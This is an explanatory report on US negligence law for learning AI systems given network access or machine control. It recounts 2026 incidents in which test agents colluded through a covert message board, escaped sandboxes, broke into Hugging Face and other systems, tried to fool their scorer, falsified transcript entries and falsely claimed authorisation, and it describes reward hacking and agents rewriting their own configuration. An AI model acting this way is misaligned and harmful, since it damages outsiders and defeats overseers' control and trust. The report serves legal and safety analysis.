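# Connecting learning AI systems to networks and machines: reasonable precautions and negligence

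## Learning systems, real-world connections and the meaning of negligence

AI companies give their systems internet access, user accounts and, in some products, control of physical equipment. Some do this before training has finished. These systems are useful because they work out for themselves how to do a task, which also means nobody can list in advance everything they will do. When one of them injures a person or damages property, a court in the United States will usually start from the law of negligence, under which people and companies pay for harm that reasonable care would have prevented. Deciding what care was reasonable requires knowing something about how the systems learn, what a connection allows them to do, and what engineers could have done to prevent the harm.

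### Learned systems and reinforcement learning

A learned system is software whose behaviour comes mainly from training on data or rewards, rather than from rules written by hand. In a tax program, by contrast, a programmer typed in the rate, and anyone who doubts the result can find that line. The nearest equivalent in a learned system is the model's weights, a large set of numbers that training adjusts until the outputs score well. Engineers can make mistakes in the model or in the rest of the AI system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes the model, the program that takes inputs and produces outputs, from the AI system, which adds other parts such as a user interface or content filters.

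Large language models, which drive most current agents, learn in stages. Developers first train them on fixed text to predict each piece from the pieces before it, and at this stage the model does not act on anything. Reinforcement learning comes later and strengthens behaviour that earned a reward. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) gives the usual formal description, which has five parts (S, A, P, R, γ). S is the set of situations the system may face, and A is the set of actions it can take. P gives the probability that an action leads from one situation to another, R gives the reward for an action, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones. Training searches for a policy, a way of choosing actions, that maximises the expected total reward, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ….

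Only R represents what the designers want. If an action they would have forbidden earns reward, it counts in the sum just as an intended action does, which engineers call reward hacking. The learner also has to try actions to find out what reward they earn, so it will take some bad ones. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as "inherently circular", since the system's own actions produce the data it then learns from.

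### Agents

An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a command line or a machine interface. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's classic definition, which *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) repeats, is much wider. It covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, so a thermostat would count. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed products, used a narrower test that required, among other criteria, that a product could reliably make at least three tool calls by itself from a high-level instruction.

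An agent's tools determine what it can do to the world. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, sorted 177,436 publicly available tools into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which change something outside the model, such as by editing a file, sending an email or steering a drone. An agent without action tools can mislead its user but cannot itself move money or delete a database. Action tools' share of use rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein inferred use from downloads, and a downloaded tool may go unused, so the trend is more reliable than the exact percentages.

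### Two meanings of "open-ended"

An open-ended learning system, in the broad sense that matters for liability, is a learned system that finds its own way to achieve loosely specified goals, so nobody can list its actions in advance. Many agents fit this definition. For example, an agent instructed to make money must choose nearly everything about how to do it.

Researchers often use "open-ended" in a narrower sense. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, call a system open-ended if it keeps producing things that are both novel and learnable to some observer. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's error in predicting the product at time T after studying everything up to time t. The system is novel if, for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)], so that something harder to predict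 always lies ahead. It is learnable if further study always reduces the expected error, so that E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)] whenever t < t′ < T. Television static fails the novelty condition because once the observer has learned the statistics of the noise, there is nothing left to learn. A television that somebody keeps switching to random channels is not learnable. The Go program AlphaGo meets both conditions, because during training it kept producing play that surprised experts and that they could then learn from. AdA, an agent trained on a huge range of simulated tasks, meets them for roughly a month of training, after which the novelty levels off.

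A language model trained on a fixed body of text fails this test, because an observer who had fully modelled the text would eventually stop being surprised. Hughes and colleagues add that developers retrain such models periodically, partly on data from the models' own use, which makes the distinction less clear. An office assistant can therefore be open-ended in the broad sense but not the narrow one, and warnings from the research literature only partly apply to it.

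*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) gave an earlier version of those warnings. It contrasts directed search, where the designer writes down the goal and optimises for it, with open-ended search, where the designer sets up conditions and hopes that something good emerges. It also distinguishes what the designer wants, what the search process rewards, and what the resulting agents pursue. For example, biological evolution rewarded survival and reproduction but produced people who use birth control. In directed search the reward is a direct attempt to state the goal, whereas in open-ended search it is a guess about what might lead there. Ecoffet and colleagues offered few firm recommendations and thought it was still unclear whether anyone can steer open-ended search safely. They expected the near-term trouble to come from moving agents from simulation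 into the real world, because running open-ended search there was then too expensive to be practical.

Agents were already working in real inboxes when Sheth, Wehner and colleagues published *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (2025). They adopt the 2024 definition and add a condition for when a safety check is no longer valid. Let Rₜ(A) be the expected harm from a product A, given what the observer knows at time t, and let ε be the maximum acceptable risk. Certification fails if a product at time t′ is within the limit, Rₜ(Aₜ′) ≤ ε, but a later one exceeds it, Rₜ(Aₜ*) > ε. They conclude that a one-time test before release cannot establish the safety of a system that keeps changing.

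The formula describes a failure without showing that it is likely. Novelty does not imply harm (AlphaGo's strangest moves hurt nobody), and Sheth and colleagues concede that a parallel formula about human values does not follow from novelty and learnability alone. Something has to turn a surprising output into damage, and very often that is the system's connection to a network or machine. Sheth and colleagues also address the objection that constraints would spoil what makes open-ended systems valuable. They argue for analysing risks before wide deployment, without asking for a general slowdown in development. Some developers already work within limits. The experiments in *Hyperagents* (2026) tested a program that rewrites its own improvement procedure. They ran with full logs in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off from other systems. The paper still warns that such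 safeguards "may become increasingly strained" as these programs grow more capable.

### Connected in training, in evaluation or in a product

News reports of an AI "escaping" rarely make clear what stage of its lifecycle the model was in, and that stage affects both the danger and the precautions needed.

A system's weights are still changing during training, so if it reaches something it should not and the reward goes up, training makes that behaviour more likely in future. A bad action can therefore do damage both outside the model and within it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure became more frequent during a training run that contributed to one of its research models. Training reinforced these attempts, and OpenAI thinks this may have contributed to the model's break-in at another company during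 tests that July.

An evaluation is a test run that measures what a model can do or tends to do. The weights usually stay fixed, so strictly speaking the model is no longer learning, but it may not be a finished product. OpenAI reports that the model mainly responsible in July was a prototype it never intended to release. Evaluators also switch off safeguards on purpose to measure the model's full ability, which can leave a connected test less protected than the product on sale. The connection itself may be accidental or deliberate. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) covers tests that reached the internet through a misconfiguration and a British government test in which the evaluators had deliberately allowed internet access.

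In a product, the weights generally stay fixed from one release to the next, but other parts of the agent can change. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into the model and its scaffold, which is the surrounding prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Changes to the scaffold are typically faster and easier to reverse than changes to the weights, and they need no training run. Sheth and colleagues cite a report that OpenClaw, a personal agent with hundreds of thousands of users, scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file. Its user noticed two weeks later. Although the model learns only in training, the agent built around it can keep changing during an evaluation or in a product, so a test result may not describe the agent running a few days later.

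### Network access and actuation

Network access lets a system send traffic to other computers and use accounts on them. Actuation is the power to move or operate physical equipment. One command can involve both. For example, *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) describes a hypothetical cloud-based agent that manages a home's devices and turns on the electric stove while the resident sleeps, setting fire to something nearby.

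Ordinary software testing works from a specification, a list of what the program must do with each kind of input. Testers run sample inputs and compare the results with the list. This works well if the list is complete and the samples resemble real use.

One illustration involving actuation, from Ecoffet and colleagues, is a robot vacuum cleaner whose designers reward it for the dirt it collects. It discovers that it can puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt repeatedly. It would pass a test against the specification with a high score, because the mistake is in the specification, which doesn't say that the dirt must be new or that the bag must stay whole.

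The network example comes from a reported incident. An OpenClaw agent had an instruction to ask its user before acting on a full email inbox. When its working memory filled up, the mechanism that condenses old material dropped the instruction, and the agent started deleting messages. The user could not stop it remotely. The specification was right, and a short trial on a small inbox would probably have shown the agent obeying it, since the failure appeared only after a long run.

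A reasonable objection is that conventional programs also fail in states nobody tested, and that a trial on a very full inbox might well have caught this failure. An engineer who cannot predict the particular act may still be able to predict the type of failure, such as a lost instruction, and test for it.

Damage done by physical equipment can be harder to undo than the loss of emails, which may survive in a backup. For robots that go on learning, *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) treats exploration, resetting, trying out a new version and running the accepted one as separate sources of risk. Rolling back to an earlier version restores only the state of the computer and can't repair a burnt kitchen, so limits on what a trial may do have to be set before it starts.

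### The elements of negligence

A claimant in negligence has to prove a duty of care, a breach of it, causation and loss. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a hypothetical case in which researchers assessing a new model have it write a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. The worm escapes through a weakness in the company's containment and damages property worldwide.

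*Duty.* US law imposes a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. A company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, even without a contract, so the duty covers the owners of the infected machines. Duties are more limited for other kinds of injury, such as reputational or emotional harm.

The company breached its duty if a reasonable company would have contained the test better. Deciding this involves weighing the burden of a precaution against the risk it would have reduced.

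Negligence requires causation, meaning that the company's lapse led to the damage and that the link is close enough for the law to hold the company responsible. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that this can be hard to prove with AI, since a victim may never discover that a model was involved, let alone which one.

*Loss.* The claimant must have suffered harm of a kind that the law compensates.

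Foreseeability is whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated that kind of harm. It can come up under duty, breach and causation, and Abungu thinks it will be the main point of dispute for autonomous agents. Negligence also requires loss, which is easier to overlook. If an agent under test enters a stranger's server and leaves everything as it was, its makers may have been clearly at fault and still owe nothing in negligence. The server's owner may have spent money finding out that nothing was damaged, but whether a court would count that money as a loss is a separate question.

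### Carelessness, negligence and worse

In everyday speech, calling someone careless criticizes their attitude, even if they harmed nobody. In negligence law, courts decide whether someone breached a duty of care by comparing their conduct with what a reasonable person would have done. A conscientious engineer who left out an obvious check may therefore have breached that duty. Liability for negligence also requires harm, so a careless engineer who harmed nobody owes no damages.

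Gross negligence is a more extreme failure than ordinary negligence, though states define it differently. California courts define it as a lack of even scant care or an extreme departure from ordinary conduct. Texas also requires that the defendant actually knew of the extreme risk. A contract clause that waives liability for ordinary negligence often gives no protection against claims of gross negligence, and some states allow punitive damages for gross negligence.

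Recklessness means knowingly taking a substantial and unjustifiable risk, while criminal negligence does not require awareness of the risk. The Model Penal Code, a 1962 template that influenced many state criminal laws, defines criminal negligence as failing to notice such a risk when the failure is a gross deviation from reasonable care. It applies only to offences that allow it, such as negligent homicide, and a prosecutor must prove it beyond reasonable doubt.

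Suppose a company tests a model's hacking ability in a sandbox that turns out to have an open route to the internet. If the engineers checked the settings but missed one that a reasonable engineer would have caught, that is ordinary negligence. If they knew what the test was for and nobody checked anything, a claimant could argue gross negligence. If a manager saw traffic leaving the sandbox, understood that it could damage outsiders and let the run continue, the claimant could argue recklessness.

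### Norms, customs and written standards

People who accuse a company of falling short usually have some benchmark in mind, such as a norm, a custom or a written standard. A norm is a shared view of what people ought to do. A custom is what others in the same industry usually do. A written standard sets out requirements that an outsider can check, and it often comes from a body such as the International Organization for Standardization.

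Professional opinion, common practice and written rules can differ widely, as roofing shows. Roofers may all agree that a person working at height should wear a harness, yet on a given day most of the crews in a town may be working without one. A federal safety rule requires fall protection on construction sites from six feet up. That rule binds employers because it is a regulation, whereas most technical standards are voluntary until a law or a contract adopts them.

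Courts give these benchmarks different weight. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, breaching a statute meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred is powerful and sometimes conclusive evidence of negligence. Falling below the industry's safety standards, customs or best practices is also strong evidence. Compliance helps a defendant less, because courts typically treat meeting the applicable regulations as necessary but not sufficient for avoiding liability, unless the legislature has said otherwise.

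## How AI companies have usually connected their systems

A judge assessing one AI company's precautions will want to know what other companies do. In 2021 a language model that could read live web pages was a research project, but by late 2026 companies were offering agents that members of the public could use to send email and buy things.

### Early advice and WebGPT

People worried about very capable AI used to recommend keeping it off the internet. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) calls this "boxing", which means confining a system physically and limiting the information that passes in and out. A known weakness of boxing is that somebody has to read the system's output and might be talked into releasing it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, tested this in 2002 by playing a confined AI in two text conversations, and both times the person guarding the box agreed to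 let it out. Boxing never became an industry rule. Its advocates mostly had far more powerful systems in mind, and by 2022 hardly anyone was pressing AI companies to adopt it.

In December 2021, OpenAI made the best-documented early decision to connect a language model to the live web. *WebGPT*, by Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, describes how the company trained GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only browser. At each step the model received the question, the text of the current page and a summary of its earlier steps, and replied with a command from a short list, such as running a Bing search, following a link, scrolling or quoting a passage. The team first trained the model to copy about 6,000 browsing sessions by human demonstrators, then used people's comparisons of about 21,500 pairs of answers to train a second model to score answers. Human judges preferred the best version's answers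 to the demonstrators' answers 56% of the time.

The browser was connected to the live web during training as well as in use, and the paper discusses the risks. A model that could fill in web forms might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its own answer, a form of reward hacking that would harm someone else's website. Even if no human had demonstrated this, reinforcement learning would probably strengthen the behaviour once the model stumbled on it. Nakano and colleagues still judged the risk very low, because the browser had no command for filling in forms and the model seemed far too weak to get round that limit. Their best version also learned without reinforcement learning. It learned by copying the human sessions, then wrote 64 answers to each question, and the scoring model picked one.

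OpenAI was a little more cautious in its announcement and conceded that following links can have side effects. Following a link should only fetch a page, but on some badly built websites it logs the user out or deletes a file.

This reasoning depended on the models of 2021 being weak. Nakano and colleagues wrote that as models improved, developers should have to meet a higher burden of proof before giving them web access, "even at train time". They suggested tripwire tests, which raise an alarm when a model exploits something it should have left alone. OpenAI said it was working on internal safeguards. A claimant suing over a later incident could cite these passages to show that the company's own researchers had described this type of failure years earlier.

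### The argument over WebGPT

Critics on an AI safety forum accepted that GPT-3 with a browser was harmless but objected to the direction of the research, which they described as reinforcement learning on the internet. Such training rewards a model for acting independently where many actions can't be undone and supervision is hard. Some agreed that it was better to discover risky behaviour early, but wanted strong safeguards and a clear statement that this kind of work should soon stop.

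Defenders of giving models browser access thought a model clever enough to do serious damage with a browser could probably do it without one. They also argued that cutting off access would make models less useful, so developers would build cleverer ones to do the same work, and they considered cleverness the main source of danger. They expected researchers to learn a lot from a few examples of reward hacking that did little harm.

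Hilton (2022), one of the project's leaders, made a similar case in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*. He argued that more capable models need less access to cause harm, so restrictions would have to be severe to make much difference, and would hinder research to a degree he found hard to justify. He favoured assessing the risks conservatively beforehand and monitoring the work. He also advised careful thought before training models on tasks that require real-world side effects. A critic replied that partial restrictions give partial protection, and that inconvenience is a poor reason for a leading company to skip a safety measure.

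Later events support Hilton's premise better than his conclusion. In the July 2026 test that ended in a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, the sandbox's only intended outlet was a service for fetching software packages, and that outlet was enough to make the break-in possible. But an outlet that small can be removed or guarded without stopping the research. OpenAI also later found that a training run had reinforced attempts to probe its infrastructure, which is close to what the critics feared.

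### From reading pages to acting on them

OpenAI released live browsing for ChatGPT in June 2023, quickly withdrew it, and brought it back that autumn for paying customers. Fortune (2023) noted that the company announced the relaunch on social media without even a blog post.

Companies then introduced general computer use, in which a model receives an image of the screen and returns mouse clicks and keystrokes. Anthropic offered this to developers in October 2024, and OpenAI followed with a browser agent called Operator in January 2025. Nakano and colleagues had relied on their model being unable to submit forms, but an agent that can click and type can submit them. The newer models were also much more capable.

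Some companies widened access in stages. Anthropic (2026) wrote in a submission to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that it first gave its browser agent, Claude in Chrome, to about a thousand subscribers. It used what it learned from them to build safeguards before opening the agent to all paying users.

In 2026 OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse extended the same powers to personal agents that browse, send email and buy things. These products are built to have effects in the outside world, but Hilton's line concerned training, and a developer can still use a copy of an online store to train an agent to shop.

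### What developers disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* is the most detailed record of how developers describe their agents' safety. It covers 30 widely used products, 24 of which came out or gained major agent features in 2024 or 2025. Its researchers looked for eight kinds of public safety information on each product, 240 items in all, and found nothing for 135 of them.

| Public documentation of | Agents, out of 30 |
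|---|---|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| A safety framework that applies to it | 15 |
| A sandbox or similar isolation | 9 |
| A safety report on the agent itself, not just its model | 4 |
| Testing by outsiders | 3 |

The researchers read documents and tried some demonstrations but ran no safety tests. A missing entry therefore means that they found no public statement about a safeguard, though the company may have had it anyway. They gave every company four weeks to correct its entries, but only four companies sent substantive comments. The figures show that companies often publish nothing about a safeguard, but they don't establish that safeguards are rare.

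The products differed widely. ChatGPT Agent worked on a computer hosted by OpenAI, with limited network access from its command line, and asked the user for approval before sensitive steps such as paying. Perplexity's Comet browser did not ask for such approval once it had a task, and Perplexity documented no sandbox for it. HubSpot's Breeze agents mainly worked on a customer's internal records and required approval by default, although customers could set up automatic tasks that didn't. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only product with public information in all eight categories, while the products from Manus and Moonshot had it in only one.

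The latest comparison of the companies that make the models is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June from public material and a company survey. On a scale where an A is worth 4.0, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32. The other five scored below 1, with Mistral last at 0.33. The scores average the experts' judgments of safety in general, and none of the six areas graded is specifically about network access or control of machines.

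Some of the findings are still relevant to who can stop a dangerous connection. The reviewers advised OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before using a model widely inside the company. They could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without its executives' agreement. They also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally as danger thresholds approached. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that voluntary safety rules were eroding before governments had replaced them.

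### What businesses allow their agents to do

Businesses that buy agents also decide what to connect them to. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reported a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, of whom 70% said they let AI take decisions and actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Although 84% claimed to know how their AI systems reach data and other systems, only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes. Sixty-two per cent agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. When asked for their two main controls, only a quarter chose an explicit definition of what the agent may do, making it the least chosen option.

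Other surveys from the same autumn had similar results. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey of 3,600 decision-makers, more than half of whom said their AI could act on its own. *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) reports that 43% of organisations with agents in Microsoft 365 had completed a permissions review. That figure comes from Syskit, which sells software for managing Microsoft 365. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that about two thirds of enterprises had seen an agent go beyond its intended task.

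Security vendors benefit from alarming results, and respondents describe their own firms from memory. But 62% is a large share to admit doing things in the wrong order, and people probably understate such mistakes more than they exaggerate them. The surveys are weaker evidence about AI developers, because giving an office assistant too many permissions at a bank is quite different from testing an unreleased model's hacking skills in a laboratory.

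### The reasons companies give

Anthropic argues that if a person must approve every action an agent takes, much of the benefit disappears and the person might as well do the task. This is a good argument against constant approval, but it does not justify unlimited access, because an agent can work uninterrupted inside a sandbox. Anthropic's submission lists sandboxes and minimal permissions among the established precautions.

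Narrow permissions are harder to write than they may seem. For example, Anthropic describes an agent with no email access that passes on a message by editing a calendar invitation. In Zorz's article, Raghu Nandakumara, an executive at the security company Illumio, says that firms put off restricting an agent until they understand it better, and that they rarely reach that point. This explains the delay but doesn't excuse it, because a firm can start with narrow permissions and widen them as it learns more.

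*Realistic tests.* To find out how dangerous a model is, a developer has to let it attempt dangerous tasks, which is why OpenAI switched off its cyberattack filters before the July test. But a realistic test does not always require internet access. OpenAI had meant the package service to be the models' only route to the internet, so the need for realism explains why the filters were off but not why the models could get around that limit. Hilton's argument that early experiments reveal problems while the stakes are low assumes that the experimenter is the one harmed by a failure, but Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the test.

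Anthropic warned that overly restrictive approaches could help companies and countries that care less about security get ahead. Justin Cappos, a professor at New York University, said in the university's *What Went Wrong* that competitive pressure leaves companies little incentive to impose safety controls unilaterally. Consistent with this, some companies have weakened their promises to pause by making them conditional on what competitors do.

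Anthropic also partly answers its own warning by pointing out that large customers and regulated industries demand security guarantees before they trust an agent with sensitive work, so the market rewards some precautions. But those customers are paying for their own protection. If a model breaks into an unrelated server during a test, the server's owner is not a customer and has no bargaining power. Competition may explain why a whole industry takes too little care to protect outsiders, which is one reason courts do not let industry custom settle whether a company was negligent.

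### What outsiders cannot see

Nearly all of this evidence concerns products. The Agent Index excludes systems that companies use only internally, and the business surveys cover customers. No comparable data exist on how often laboratories give models outbound access during training or evaluation, or on what they check first.

Reporting law does little to fill the gap. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days of discovery. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. The duty also excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running in July, and reporting an incident to the state does not by itself inform the public. When the article appeared, only OpenAI and Anthropic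 had disclosed containment failures, and KQED cautioned that other developers' silence did not mean they had had none. Meta and Google later confirmed their own.

The owner of a website may not know that an agent has visited. According to the Agent Index, only seven of the 30 products publish stable identifying details that a site can check, and six present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. ChatGPT Agent was the only one to sign its requests cryptographically, which lets a site confirm where they came from. If an unidentified agent damages a system, the system's owner may therefore need the developer's logs to show which model was responsible, and may have to sue before seeing them.

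## The 2026 incidents in which models under test reached real systems

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' AI models and datasets. By the end of September, Anthropic, Meta, Google and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had reported incidents of their own. The best-documented cases all began with cybersecurity evaluations, in which a model must break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of data called the "flag". Most of the evidence comes from the organisations that ran the tests, whose dates and logs are more reliable than their explanations of the models' behaviour.

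### What OpenAI saw in May and June

OpenAI's ExploitGym evaluation measures whether a model can exploit a specified software weakness. The only intended way out of its sandboxes was Artifactory, a package store made by JFrog. OpenAI ran Artifactory on its own research network and also used it in training.

The first signs of trouble came during training. According to OpenAI's technical report, on May 8 an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on online files it could not open. It tried and failed to reach the internet through the package store, but it left a file there. Four days later, another agent left a note in the store asking for someone to upload a different missing file. Other agents found these notes and added their own, so agents that should have been working alone were exchanging messages through the store. OpenAI had given them all the same login, so they could do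 this without exploiting a security flaw.

By May 26, agents had also used a flaw in the store to get online. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not report what the team did next.

On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the package store. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted staff that something was scanning the research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that its agents were using the store as a message board and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

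Agents kept using the store heavily until it crashed late on July 4. On July 5, responders found an unauthorised user account and other changes showing that agents had taken over the store. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Over the next day OpenAI put a rebuilt store into use, removed the shared login from new runs and blocked the weak points it had found. It told JFrog about the flaw on July 6 and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7.

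OpenAI adds that the message board and its significance "were not apparent" at that time to the leaders responsible for incident response. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that responders had already identified the board by June 27. Both can be true if the responders' findings never reached those leaders. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules for passing on such findings.

### The intrusion and its discovery

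Within a day of the restart, agents were online again through the rebuilt store, and they soon had a new message board. On July 10, one of them found 14 Hugging Face user credentials left exposed in a public dataset and posted them to the board. Early on July 11, an agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose some of the company's own credentials, and by that afternoon agents were running commands on the company's machines. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one program on one server to having administrator access across several groups of machines.

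The agents ran code on 41 of the production servers that process users' datasets. They also downloaded four private code repositories and a limited amount of internal data. Hugging Face shut them out on July 13. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, and it had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. Other outsiders were also affected, including a customer of the cloud company Modal. One agent broke into an application that the customer had left open to the public, and agents then used it as a base for the attack.

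Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

At 12:03 UTC on July 19, an alert revealed that agents in ExploitGym runs were now attacking OpenAI's own network. After the alert, agents read 956 entries in a store of OpenAI's passwords and keys before responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved and contacted Hugging Face, and the two companies realized they were investigating the same attack. OpenAI made the incident public the following day. By July 25, it had stopped all training and use of the research model that was mainly responsible.

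### Unsolved tasks and OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI blames a combination of impossible tasks, a model that rarely gave up, and messages from other agents that drew it away from its goal. The evidence about the tasks is strong. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore nearly fifty times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work.

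OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that came from a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", but its own dates count against this interpretation. Agents had set up a message board and got online in May, and had taken over the package store in June. On May 26, agents in an unrelated training experiment used strangers' exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has found no evidence that this was connected to the July attack, but it shows that the same kind of behaviour had occurred before. Only the successful break-in at another company was new in July. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

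The company also argues, based on preliminary experiments done after the event, that the safeguards on its commercial products would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. But those safeguards were not running during the test.

### The review by METR and Redwood Research

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the agents' side of the attack in much more detail. METR, which evaluates AI models, and the research organisation Redwood Research sent three investigators to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They worked from the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

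About 1,200 agents had used the board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% were copies of the unreleased research model. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released to the public.

OpenAI and Hugging Face both concluded that the agents wanted to steal answers, but METR thinks most of them attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and inferred that the scoring program would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

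METR had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model classified the main motive as understanding the scorer for about 60 agents, and as finding solutions or records of other agents' attempts for about 30. METR did not have time to check these classifications closely, and the two motives often overlapped. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers better would not have stopped agents that were looking for something else.

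METR also reports that ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. Their estimate is higher than OpenAI's 22%, perhaps because a model can sometimes get a correct answer by a route the task forbids.

Many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One reasoned "task impossible, peers doing it" and carried on. Another recognised the activity as malicious and refused to join. METR searched the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. All the examples METR found were small tests aimed at the scorer rather than at people, though it could not rule out having missed subtler ones.

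Critics objected to calling this review independent. OpenAI set the dates it covered, agreed with the investigators on the seven questions it would address, and could remove any non-public information from the published text. OpenAI also supplied free computing worth about $400,000. The investigators could not run the research model themselves. There was so much material that they left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. One critic wanted reviewers to have the kind of access and editorial freedom that US transport accident investigators have.

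METR took no fee, and it states that OpenAI made no important redactions beyond those marked in the text. OpenAI twice invited the investigators back and gave them more data after they pointed out gaps. METR also acknowledges that it worried about discouraging other companies from letting investigators in, and that this affected its drafting. The result was still unflattering to OpenAI. One of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" in a personal essay for Planned Obsolescence, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

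The review's narrow scope is a bigger problem for anyone assessing OpenAI's conduct. The review did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or how the company handled the incident. METR can confirm much about what the agents did between July 8 and July 13, but the account of what staff knew on June 27 and July 5 comes from OpenAI. The company hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings.

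### Anthropic's open connection

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations and began searching its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reports that models broke into real systems in six of the 141,006 runs in which they could have got online. Three organisations were affected, one of them in four of the runs.

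These models could reach the internet without breaking out of their test environments, which an outside company, Irregular, had built. A misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic had left a connection open, and neither company noticed. Anthropic had told the models in their instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic wrote to the three organisations on July 27. The two it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

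The 141,006 runs were those in which a model could have got online, including runs in which it never did. Six in 141,006 therefore doesn't measure how often a model that finds an open connection will attack someone.

In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had also missed. It was in another set of runs with internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts with an automated filter and had its model Claude review the 9.2 million that the filter flagged. It found nothing else as serious. The total came to seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work.

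### How Anthropic's models reacted to real targets

Anthropic ran resampling experiments on the three incidents it already knew about in July. To test whether evidence that a target was real changed what the model did, rather than just what it wrote, researchers took the transcript up to a chosen point, changed some of what the model had seen, and had the model continue from there many times.

Claude Opus 4.7 had to attack a fictional company with nearly the same name as a real one. In four runs it failed to find the flag on the practice target, came across the real company's website and attacked that instead. It gained access to several hundred rows of data, and in the most aggressive run it deleted a user's account. The model wrote that the website and its users were real but treated them as part of the exercise. When researchers paused the transcript and asked whether it had authorisation,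 it answered yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had granted the authorisation, the model always conceded that it had none.

In the resampling experiments, Opus 4.7 acted against the real website about 69% of the time. Adding a record showing that the business had existed for years made almost no difference. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and nearly all of those cases consisted of reading pages or data. An explicit ban from the operator cut the rate to zero.

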